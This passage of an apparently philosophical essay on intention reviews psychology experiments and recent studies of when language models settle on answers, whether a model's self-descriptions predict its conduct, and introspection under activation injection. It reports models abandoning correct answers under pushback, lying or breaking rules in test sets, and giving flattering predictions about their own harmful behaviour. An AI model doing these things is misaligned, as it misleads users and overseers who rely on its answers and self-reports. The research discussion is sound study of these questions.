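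These experiments support the weak reading of the permeability condition but provide much less evidence about the strong reading. An average can't show whether a few people changed a lot or many changed a little, so some participants may have had intentions that influenced nothing. The questionnaires also don't reliably show who had made up their minds. If a student's agreement with "I intend to exercise" rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, she may have formed an intention, strengthened one she already had, or only come to like the idea more.

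### If-then plans

Lena could make her decision more specific by telling herself that after she hangs up her coat on Friday, she will go straight to her boss's office. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention, a plan to do a particular thing when a particular situation arises.

In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and send it in soon afterwards. They had some students choose beforehand when and where to write it. About three-quarters of these students wrote the report on time, compared with about a third of the others. Both groups had taken on the same task, so the difference came from planning when and where to do it.

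*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. These averages are probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish small studies with disappointing results.

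Larger trials outside the laboratory have produced smaller effects. When Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) prompted a company's employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu shot, the vaccination rate rose by about four percentage points. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked some of 877 people at a gym to schedule their visits for the next two weeks by day and time. Those people came no more often than people who had only recorded their past visits. It may be easier to plan for a single appointment than for a repeated activity.

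*The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) found that if-then plans to study helped only students who strongly intended to study. Such plans therefore seem to help people carry out an intention they still have, unlike Lena's scheduled email, which goes out whatever she now intends.

For the permeability condition, this means that two people can be equally settled on the same action and still differ in how much their decisions change what they do. Someone who intends to write a report is less likely to write it if she has no plan for when, but that doesn't mean she doesn't intend to. About a third of the students without a plan sent their reports in on time.

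### Sticking with a restaurant

All these studies depend on people reporting what they intend or agreeing to a task. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, didn't mention intentions to their participants. They asked people to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. To model an agent driven only by desire, they also had a simulated agent play the same games. It valued both restaurants equally and chose its moves by the total reward it could expect, with some random noise.

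In the first of four experiments, 50 students knew that the figure might drift to a neighbouring square at random. In the last round, the experimenters controlled the drift. Suppose a player is ten steps from both restaurants and moves towards the one on the left. The program pushes the figure one square to the right instead, so the left restaurant is now eleven steps away and the right one nine. Switching to the right restaurant would take fewer steps, but 35 of the 50 players carried on to the restaurant they had first headed for, which Cheng and colleagues call goal perseverance. The simulated agent never did this in 50 runs.

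The second experiment used crossroads with two equally short paths. One path led to only one of the restaurants, while the other kept both within easy reach. The simulated agent had no preference between the paths, but people came to prefer the one that closed off an option. This preference appeared only if players had taken a few steps before reaching the crossroads. Cheng and colleagues call it self-binding, after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. A third experiment repeated the test online with 61 people.

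| Steps before the crossroads | Chose the path to one restaurant, laboratory | Chose the path to one restaurant, online |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested |

The first two laboratory figures are too close to 50% to rule out chance. The online figure of 34% is clearly below 50%, so people who reached the crossroads immediately preferred to keep their options open. About half the players in a second online group took the same path on maps where it led to both restaurants, so the layout of the barriers is unlikely to explain the result.

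In the last experiment, 20 people collected dots in a game like Pac-Man. There were always two dots on the screen, and whenever a player reached one, a new one appeared. If the new dot and the leftover dot were equally far away, players chose the leftover one somewhat more often, with odds of about 1.34 to 1. They also set off towards it faster, after 353 milliseconds instead of 405. Players chose the leftover dot 17% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but they chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps farther away than the leftover one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that players had already settled on their next target while still on the way to the current one.

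The Pac-Man result is the least convincing of the three. Players had been able to see the leftover dot for longer and had to notice the new one first, which might make them slower to choose the new one even if they hadn't already settled on a dot. Perseverance and self-binding are harder to explain this way, since both restaurants were visible throughout.

To explain why people kept going towards their goal after the push, Cheng and colleagues favour the idea that people act partly for an imagined observer, and so choose moves that make their goals easy to read. They cite a follow-up study in which people persevered more when someone was watching, though they say they didn't design the four experiments to test this idea. They also consider whether people stick to a goal to save themselves the trouble of planning again, but planning a route across an empty grid takes almost no thought, and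 players had to compare the two paths at a crossroads before they could prefer one.

Either explanation fits the permeability condition, because on both, what a player has settled on affects her later moves. A defender of the desire theory could reply that the players also wanted to be consistent or to avoid rethinking, and that the simulated agent lacked these desires. The experiments refute only the simple version of the theory, in which people want only to reach a restaurant quickly. They also can't show that intentions must influence behaviour, because the researchers inferred each player's intention from where she first went. They would not have detected the intention of a player who had settled on the left restaurant but moved no differently.

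The crossroads also bear on whether forming an intention requires deliberation. Cheng and colleagues think it does, and that players needed several steps to form one. In the first experiment, players who took longer to reveal where they were going were also more likely to stick to their goal, with the odds about 22% higher for each further step. The crossroads are better evidence, because the researchers varied the number of steps themselves. But nobody recorded what the players were thinking on the way. They might have been comparing the restaurants, though these were equally good and so there was little to compare, or they might have drifted towards one and got used to the idea. The results suggest that becoming settled on a goal takes time, but they don't show that it requires weighing reasons.

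The age at which children start to stick to their plans may depend on the task. Cheng and colleagues mention a study in which six-year-olds acted with commitment much as adults do, but five-year-olds did not. In a study by Chu and Schulz, four- to six-year-olds chose between tasks such as helping a hungry kitten and helping a lost one, and tended to stay with their choice even when it later became more demanding than the alternative. Neither result settles whether the toddler dragging a chair to the kitchen counter has an intention.

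### Weighing pros and cons after deciding

Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, found that the effect of deliberation on people's goal commitment depends on whether they have already decided. By "goal commitment" they mean how determined someone is to pursue a goal and how unwilling to give it up.

In their first study, the researchers asked 58 students to name a personal goal, such as changing their main subject. One group named a goal they had decided to pursue, and the other named one they were still undecided about. All the students then listed the good and bad consequences of pursuing the goal and of not pursuing it. On a seven-point scale, commitment rose from 6.1 to 6.6 among those who had decided and fell from 5.7 to 5.2 among the undecided. A second study with 118 students found the same pattern.

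The second study also suggests why. When researchers asked students how likely each consequence was, those who had decided gave the advantages of their goal an average likelihood of 80%, compared with 64% among the undecided. The two groups gave the disadvantages almost the same likelihood. Students who had decided seem to have defended their decision while appearing to weigh it.

Two further studies measured behaviour. In one, people worked on very difficult anagrams for as long as they liked. Those who believed they had chosen this task spent an average of 911 seconds on it, compared with 314 seconds for those who were still trying it out. In the other, students considered improving either their time management, which most students had decided to do, or their creativity, which most were undecided about. The next day the researchers sent them a link to an advice website, which 13 people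 in the time management group (28%) and 4 in the creativity group (9%) visited.

None of the four studies included people who didn't list pros and cons. The students who had decided to manage their time better might have visited the website just as often without the exercise, because they had already decided. They might also have found advice on time management more useful than advice on creativity. The first two studies are stronger on this point because they measured commitment before and after, although answering the same questions twice could itself have had some effect.

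Only the undecided students were deliberating in the strict sense, since the others had already settled the question. Deliberating made the undecided students less committed. This doesn't refute the deliberation condition, because these students had not yet reached an answer, but it suggests that commitment comes from settling the question and not from the amount of thought beforehand. The results also lend some support to Moran's advice for Sartre's gambler, since people who had decided became more committed by going back to the reasons for their goal, even if they didn't weigh those reasons fairly.

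### Defending a choice one never made

In the experiments so far, researchers measured the effects of decisions that people had made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to separate making a decision from its effects. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face they found more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches.

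When people didn't notice the switch, they usually defended a choice they had never made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs again after a switch, and the participants became more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down.

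The method used to study judgements of facial attractiveness also works on voting intentions. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment conducted before a Swedish general election. The researchers asked people which of two coalitions they intended to vote for and what they thought about issues that divided the two. They then secretly changed some of the answers to favour the other side and asked people to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and by the end as many as 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions. The researchers didn't find out how anyone voted.

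Something similar could happen to Lena. Suppose that on Sunday she decides to stay and writes this in a notebook. Someone then changes the entry to say that she will resign. On Monday she reads it, believes it, and tells Nadia why she is leaving. On Tuesday she turns down the season ticket. She now behaves like someone who decided on Sunday to resign, and her dispositions have changed because she believes she made that decision, although she never did.

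One explanation is that her dispositions respond to what she thinks she has decided, whether or not she has, so her belief about Sunday was enough. Another is that she made up her mind on Monday, while giving Nadia her reasons. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found evidence for both in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They altered people's answers to political questions, then asked some participants only to confirm the altered answers and others to argue for them as well. A week later, both groups' attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments.

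We would expect the larger shift if people who argue for a position often come to hold it by answering the question afresh. The shift also fits McGeer's view that people live up to what they say about themselves. If this is what happened to Lena, she formed a real intention on Monday and was wrong only about when she had formed it, so her case doesn't count against the deliberation condition. The smaller shift among people who merely confirmed an answer is harder to reconcile with that condition, because they seem to have acquired a lasting attitude from a mistake about their own past, with little or no weighing of reasons.

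On either explanation, Lena's real decision on Sunday, which was to stay, did not affect her dispositions. But a researcher who recorded only what she said on Monday and did on Tuesday would conclude that her decision on Sunday had shaped her behaviour. To check this, the researcher would also need to know what she had decided before anyone told her.

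## Experiments on how language models settle on an action

If a researcher asks Lena on Wednesday whether she still means to resign, the question may start her thinking again. Researchers can question a language model partway through its reasoning without affecting the original run. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and a program picks one and adds it. A reasoning model first writes a trace in this way and then an action, which depends on both the trace and the instructions. Researchers can therefore copy the text up to any point in the trace, add a phrase to the copy that calls for an immediate answer, and read off how probable each action is.

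These probabilities show what the model would do if it had to act now, which may not be something it has settled on. Lena would have chosen on Saturday if someone had forced her to, although she hadn't made up her mind. Researchers therefore also track when the favoured answer stops changing.

### Finding the key

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI that anyone can download and inspect. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, wrote a reasoning trace, and then moved left, right, up or down.

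The researchers interrupted the traces of 1,276 such decisions at up to 80 points each. They defined commitment as the earliest point from which the favoured move stayed the same until the trace ended. For example, if the model favoured up, right and up at the first three of eight points, then right at the remaining five, it committed to going right at the fourth point.

The model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through the trace, after changing its favoured move six times on average. It gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace, not far above the 0.25 of an even split, and 0.92 over the last quarter.

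Okcu and colleagues say that "commitment" is an operational term, defined by their measuring procedure, and isn't evidence of intentionality. The caution is justified, because every sequence of favoured moves has a last change. You could find the last turn of a weathervane before sunset in the same way. The model did become less likely to switch as it went on, which is more like settling a question. But even when it gave one move a probability above 0.9, it still had a 9% chance of switching at least once more.

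In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model announced its move. The favoured move had almost always stopped changing by then, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This lead is probably longer because the researchers didn't count a sentence as an announcement if the model mentioned a different move afterwards. For example, "I'll go right" would not have counted if it was followed by "going up would hit a wall".

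The model's writing also changed around the commitment point. Before it, 68% of the sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the problem. Much of what looks like deliberation therefore came after the favoured move had stopped changing. These figures are rough, though, because gpt-oss-20b itself classified the sentences.

The reasoning after the commitment point didn't change the move, by definition, but it might have done so if it had turned out differently. Researchers can identify the commitment point only by looking back from the end of the trace. If a late check had uncovered a wall and changed the favoured move, they would have placed the commitment after that check.

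The researchers also tried to find out why the model changed its mind by asking it, during some traces, about nearby walls, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the favoured move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. So the model was rarely correcting a mistake about its immediate surroundings, but it might still have been working out a longer route, which these questions didn't cover.

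### Whether reasoning brings actions into line

Reasoning should help an agent choose what it has most reason to do, given its beliefs and values. To test this, Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs and values. For its beliefs, they trained small classifiers to read its position, and whether it had the key, from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then inferred from its moves the values that would best explain them.

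The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the estimated beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. In the researchers' example, going up has an expected value of 3.95 and going right has an expected value of 2.47, so a model that goes right has a gap of 1.48.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In situations the classifiers hadn't seen in training, their accuracy at identifying the model's exact position fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% afterwards, so the model's representation of its position didn't become clearer.

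The model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs and values better after it had reasoned, as we would expect if it deliberated. But the researchers estimated its values separately before and after reasoning. In new situations, the first set of values predicted only 29% of its moves, compared with 25% for guessing, and the second set predicted 45%. The moves may have fitted poorly before reasoning partly because the first set described the model's preferences badly.

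The experiment can't show whether a decision influences later moves, because the model saw no record of its earlier positions or moves. If it planned to fetch the key, it had to work out that plan again at the next step. Any permeability would have to appear within a single trace.

### Moving text and editing activations

Okcu and colleagues gave a model the instructions and grid from one decision, followed by the beginning of a reasoning trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the borrowed trace, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on the grid it was shown. Even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the trace, the model followed reasoning about a different situation despite having the correct grid in its prompt.

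They also added one sentence to the model's own trace, saying that on another look at the grid, the correct move was the one the model ranked second. The model then had to answer at once.

| Probability of the move it originally made | Switched to the move in the added sentence |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the model's favoured move in only 9.6% of cases, so the sentence's content mattered. The content mattered less when the model already strongly favoured a move.

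This resistance is somewhat like the stability Bratman expects of intentions, but a bare assertion still overturned most preferences, even among the firmest. A person who remembers having just double-checked something also has some reason to trust the result, though she could normally check again before acting, which the model had no chance to do.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers could use the last 12 tokens' activations to estimate fairly well how decisively the model favoured one move. But when they pushed these activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random direction. When they replaced all the activations for those tokens with ones from another trace, the model made the intended switch in 20.8% of cases.

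Text can affect a model only through its activations, so the text can't control the move independently of them. The edits may have missed the activations that mattered. They also left the rest of the trace in place, so the model may still have been drawing on its earlier reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the information controls what the model does.

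### Settling a yes-or-no question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tried to measure more exactly when a model settles on an answer. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "even" or "odd", and finally "yes" or "no".

Before the answer appeared, they calculated after every token how likely the model was to continue with each verdict. They compared the two using

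δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose the model gives a 6% probability to continuing with a yes verdict and 0.75% to continuing with a no verdict. Both are low because the model will probably write something else first. Yes is eight times as likely as no, so δ is about 2.1. If we consider only these two continuations, yes has a probability of 89%.

Zhang and colleagues place commitment at the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, provided the favoured answer doesn't change before the verdict. They counted the tokens between this point and the answer. They also varied the wording and the words used for the answers, and tried a task in which the model had to say which of two sums was larger.

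| Task | Average tokens before the answer | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Even or not | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Even or not, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 |
| Even or not, with "affirmative" and "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 |

In a stricter repetition the lead was shorter, but the preference still settled before the answer appeared.

The leads for the first three tasks are less impressive than they look, because the model had to write "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, which revealed the verdict on the fifth. The comparison task is more striking, because the preference typically settled about five or six tokens in, when the model had hardly begun to write out the sums. The model may have worked out the answer internally from the numbers in the question, or started with a guess and kept to it. The method can't distinguish these possibilities, since it tracks the answer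 the model will give, whether right or wrong. The model got 16% of the comparisons wrong, and in most of those it had also settled on its wrong answer in advance.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the easy mistake of assuming that the model already favours an answer because the answer is predictable. Their model always chose the most probable next token, so restarting it at any point would give the same answer every time, even if the model did not yet favour that answer. Similarly, in Hieronymi's story about the chip, you can know, before you have decided, that you will decide to walk.

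Even a perfect measurement here would tell us little about intention, because whether a sum is even isn't a practical question that anyone can settle by deciding. The nearest human parallel is forming a belief. The results suggest that a written calculation doesn't always determine a model's answer, and so that a trace can look like deliberation without being the process that produced the answer. They don't show that the model answered without any calculation.

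### One answer tilting the next

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how a model's answer to one question changes its answer to another. For example, a model might be asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and compared the probability that it would answer "yes" to the second question. The conversations were otherwise identical, so the inserted word must have caused any difference in that probability.

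He tested 22 models on 3,600 pairs of questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. For 21 of the models, changing the first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. For the other, a very small model called Qwen3-0.6B, the average was 71 points.

The first answer didn't always make the same answer to the second question more likely. That can be reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-0.6B, a first "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely for every pair of questions. This looks like a tendency to repeat a word rather than an attempt to be consistent.

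The effect also depended on training. Base models have learned only to continue text, and developers train instruction-tuned models further to follow instructions. For each model, Armstrong calculated the average difference between its activations after "Yes" and after "No". He then added a fixed amount of this difference to its activations after a "No" and recorded the questions where this made a second "yes" less likely.

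| Model | Pairs where the first answer pulled the second the same way | Questions where the added "Yes" signal made "yes" less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later instruction-tuned release | 12% | 96% |

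In all three families, the base model was more likely to follow one "Yes" with another. Instruction tuning might make models more sensitive to how two questions are related, but the results for the last model in the table cast doubt on this. Its first answer shifted its second towards the same answer in 12% of pairs under instructions to answer an opinion survey, and in 81% under instructions to be a helpful assistant. The new role didn't change how being a sport is related to being a hobby, so the reversal doesn't seem to be a response to reasons.

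When Armstrong removed the "Yes" signal from the activations, at most 17% of the first answer's effect remained in any model. In some models, removing the signal also changed many answers to questions asked on their own, including about a third of the answers from the first instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The signal therefore seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no, as well as a record of the earlier answer.

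Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", but the models hadn't given the first answers. In this respect they resemble the people in the choice-blindness experiments, who defended choices they hadn't made. The results show that a recorded answer can influence later ones, but permeability requires an agent's dispositions to change because of a commitment it has actually made.

### Writing about Putin by choice

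Psychologists have long found that people who write an essay against their own view often move towards the position they defended, especially if they think they chose to write it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, does the same. The figures used here come from the study's preprint; the study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

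In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote 900 essays that praised Vladimir Putin, criticised him or, for comparison, explained the normal distribution. In half the conversations about Putin, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the other half, they said that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. After each essay, they asked it to rate Putin and told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

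The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable view.

| Essay | Told which to write | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings after a favourable and a critical essay differed by 1.76 when the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write the essay and by 2.32, about a third more, when they offered it a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when offered a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays' quality. Adjusting for these quality ratings hardly changed the result.

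Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, though they don't claim it is conscious or has free will. They accept that the essay may have affected the ratings simply by being in the conversation, but argue that this wouldn't explain why the apparent choice mattered.

In a published criticism, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues repeated the first of the two studies, which hadn't varied the choice. Sometimes GPT-4o wrote the essay, and sometimes they gave it one in the user's message. Its ratings moved towards the essay's view in both cases. This is strong evidence that writing the essay doesn't explain the basic shift, but it doesn't directly address the effect of choice.

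The preprint of the criticism adds, more generally, that apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers. An offer of a choice is also part of the conversation's text, and the two sets of instructions used different words. The conversation alone could therefore make the answers differ, although Lehr and colleagues assume it couldn't. GPT-4o had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which probably includes many people standing by what they freely chose, and it could reproduce this pattern without having chosen anything.

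In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had always described the behaviour as mimicry and that new data refute the critics' evidence. The effect of choice remains the most interesting result for permeability, because it suggests that a model's later behaviour may depend on whether it was apparently free to decide. But the effect was on GPT-4o's attitude to Putin within one conversation, and the researchers had told the model which choice they wanted.

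### Telling a decision from other text

These results support a general objection to attributing intentions to language models. Everything a model writes depends on the text before it, so a plan may influence the model's next action in the same way as a borrowed trace, an inserted "Yes" or a user's essay. If so, we can explain why the model follows its plan without supposing that it intends anything.

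The objection needs more than the fact that the influence works through text. Lena's decision influences her on Friday through whatever it left in her brain, and nobody thinks this means she had no intention. A model's trace might play a similar part. The objection is stronger if the same text has the same effect whether or not the model made a decision, because the decision then adds nothing to the explanation.

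Researchers could test whether a language model forms something like an intention by presenting the same move in three conversations. In one, the model would decide to go left. In another, it would read a forecast that it will go left, and in a third, it would read that another player has decided to go left. The researchers would then make going right slightly better, or block the way left. A model with something like an intention should stick to going left more often after deciding than after reading the forecast, and give up the plan when the way was blocked. If it went left equally often in all three conversations, it would be treating its decision as just another mention of going left.

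The wording would have to be as similar as possible, or the test would have the same weakness as the experiment that offered a choice about Putin. A model might also pass because it had learned how people describe keeping to their decisions. Its decisions would still influence what it did, but the test wouldn't show that it had made a commitment it could be faulted for abandoning.

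## When language models' statements about themselves do not match their behaviour

Suppose a user asks a language model whether it would give up a correct answer just because someone insisted it was wrong. The model says it wouldn't. She then asks it a chemistry question, gets the right answer and insists the answer is wrong. The model apologises and changes its answer. If a friend did this, she might call him weak or a hypocrite. Both criticisms assume that his first statement was about himself, but a language model could have produced the same statement from what it has learned about AI assistants in general.

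### Predicting its own conduct

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's descriptions of its own behaviour are specific to that model. They used nine public test sets covering behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules during a task. They split each set into conditions and measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each. For pushback, each condition was an academic subject, so a model might abandon 30% of its correct answers in law but only 10% in chemistry.

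They then asked each model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with its actual behaviour. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero, because its predictions didn't distinguish the subjects where it was more likely to give in. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three of the most advanced, and ran each of those three with and without reasoning.

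If every assistant gives in more often on law than on chemistry, a model could predict its own behaviour from general knowledge about assistants. A good correlation between its predictions and its behaviour therefore wouldn't show self-knowledge. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour.

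| What the models had to go on | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself didn't. The figure of 0.35 may slightly overstate how well the other models did, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour and then with every other model's. Those correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the answers matched a model's own behaviour only slightly better than they matched other models' behaviour.

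Models also predicted poorly from records of their own past behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave the same records to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, it predicted better than the models that had produced them. Its correlation was 0.28, compared with 0.19 for theirs.

The models had something to know about themselves, since in some tests of rule-breaking about 97% of the reliable variation in their behaviour was specific to one model. For accuracy this share was only about 4%, because the models mostly found the same subjects difficult. When a model was shown the exact questions, its predictions about itself added a little to what other models' behaviour could predict, but this might only mean that it read the questions well. The most advanced models were no better than the small ones at describing themselves, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

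Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. When the behaviour was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

People might do badly on this test too. If someone asked Lena how often she gives in to pushy salesmen, she would have to think back over past encounters, and she would probably flatter herself. She couldn't settle the question by deciding, because it is a predictive question about how she usually behaves. Blandfort and Pawar asked models the same kind of question. Their results are a good reason not to treat a model's "I would not" as inside information. We can learn much less from them about permeability, because the models made their predictions outside the conversations in which the researchers measured their behaviour, so the predictions couldn't influence that behaviour.

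Blandfort and Pawar also gave four models further training (fine-tuning) on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in 30% of the time and learns to say so, but the training makes it give in 45% of the time. Its statement would then be accurate only for its behaviour before the training. Researchers could measure the model again and retrain it, but that might change its behaviour again.

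The models also learned only narrow skills. Training a model to state its rate for a whole condition didn't help it predict that rate from the exact questions, and training it to predict its response to a single prompt didn't help it predict how it tends to behave. A person who learns that she gives in too often may resolve to stand firm, and may then change her behaviour to match. The models' behaviour also changed, but there is no sign that it moved towards anything they had committed to doing.

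### The secret number

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how easily we can go wrong when we check a model's report of a decision against what it decided earlier. Suppose you tell a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". A few questions later, you ask which number it chose, and it answers 7. The model may not have chosen 7 at the start, though it is natural to assume that it had.

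Suppose you play the game a hundred times, and the model always writes its most probable next token until you ask for the number. All hundred conversations are identical up to that point, and so are the model's internal states, because the text so far determines them. A program then picks each answer at random, according to the model's probabilities, and the answer is 7 in some runs and 3 in others. The runs did not differ until the program picked the answers, so the model can't have chosen 7 in some and 3 in others before you asked.

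If the model had settled on 7 in every run, every other answer would be a false report, so its answers would still be poor evidence of what it had chosen. Removing the randomness so that the model always answers 7 doesn't help either, because the question changes the model's state before it answers and may itself have led it to favour 7. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence of an earlier choice "deferred commitment".

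He tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he told them to choose secretly from ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. If he asked several times during one game, the answers drifted, for example from 3 to 7 to 1. When the conversation instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared. They also kept to a choice about 99% of the time when a program picked it from their own probabilities and added it to the conversation.

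The models could retain a choice, but they had not made one in the original game. They could also explain whichever choice emerged, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

The argument applies to models that have nowhere to record a choice. If a model writes "I'll take 7" in a reasoning trace that the user can't see, the runs already differ before anyone asks, and its later answer can be a real report. If the system deletes the trace before the next question, that evidence is gone. A person might also say "done" without having picked a number and choose 7 only when asked, but we can't test this by returning her to the same state a hundred times.

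### Words put in a model's mouth

The number game does not show whether models ever use their earlier states to judge what they meant to do. Lindsey (2026) tested this with a much shorter interval in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, a sentence and asked it to say whatever word came to mind. He then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. It usually said it was an accident.

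Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern of activations for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared as its answer. He found this pattern by recording the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracting its average activations for other words. The model now tended to say that it had meant the word, and invented a reason why bread had come to mind. The text was the same as before, so the added pattern must have caused the difference.

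He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. In one, he planted the pattern for an unrelated word to check that the model wasn't just responding to interference. The planted pattern had its full effect only when it matched the answer. In the other, he planted the matching pattern only after the word had appeared, and the model still disowned the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some extent.

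The results suggest that the model judges whether it meant a word partly by using activations from before the word appeared, not only by rereading the conversation. Lindsey suggests that part of the network checks how likely the word was, given those earlier activations. Something similar might happen when a person says the wrong name and immediately knows it was a slip.

This is some evidence that a model can keep a record of what it was about to say, but it is less clear whether the record is of an intention. Lindsey uses "intentions" to mean the model's earlier predictions of the assistant's next word. For people, predicting that they will say "bread" is different from having settled on saying it. The two are harder to separate for a model, because the system normally outputs a word that the model has predicted. But the model had no reasons for or against saying "bread", and had not committed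 itself to saying it. The record also had to last only until the next question, whereas Lena's intention to resign had to last five days.

The experiment also shows how to falsify the record, since the planted pattern led the model to claim that it had meant a word it had not been going to say. A model's statement that it meant something may be evidence about its earlier activations without being evidence that it made a decision. The experiment does not conflict with Shkolnikov's argument, because Lindsey produced different states from the same text only by interfering with the model. Without interference, runs with the same text have the same record.

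Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In another experiment, he told models that he might plant a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought only about 20% of the time, though it never claimed to notice one in 100 trials where he planted nothing. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large models that anyone can download. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the thought, and they often guessed common words such as "apple".

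Both experiments asked models to notice a planted thought, which seems to depend on different parts of the network than disowning a word does, so they don't refute the result with "bread". But they show that a model's report can be partly accurate and partly invented. The model might be right that "bread" fits its earlier activations and still make up the reason it gives.

### Whether a model can have intentions

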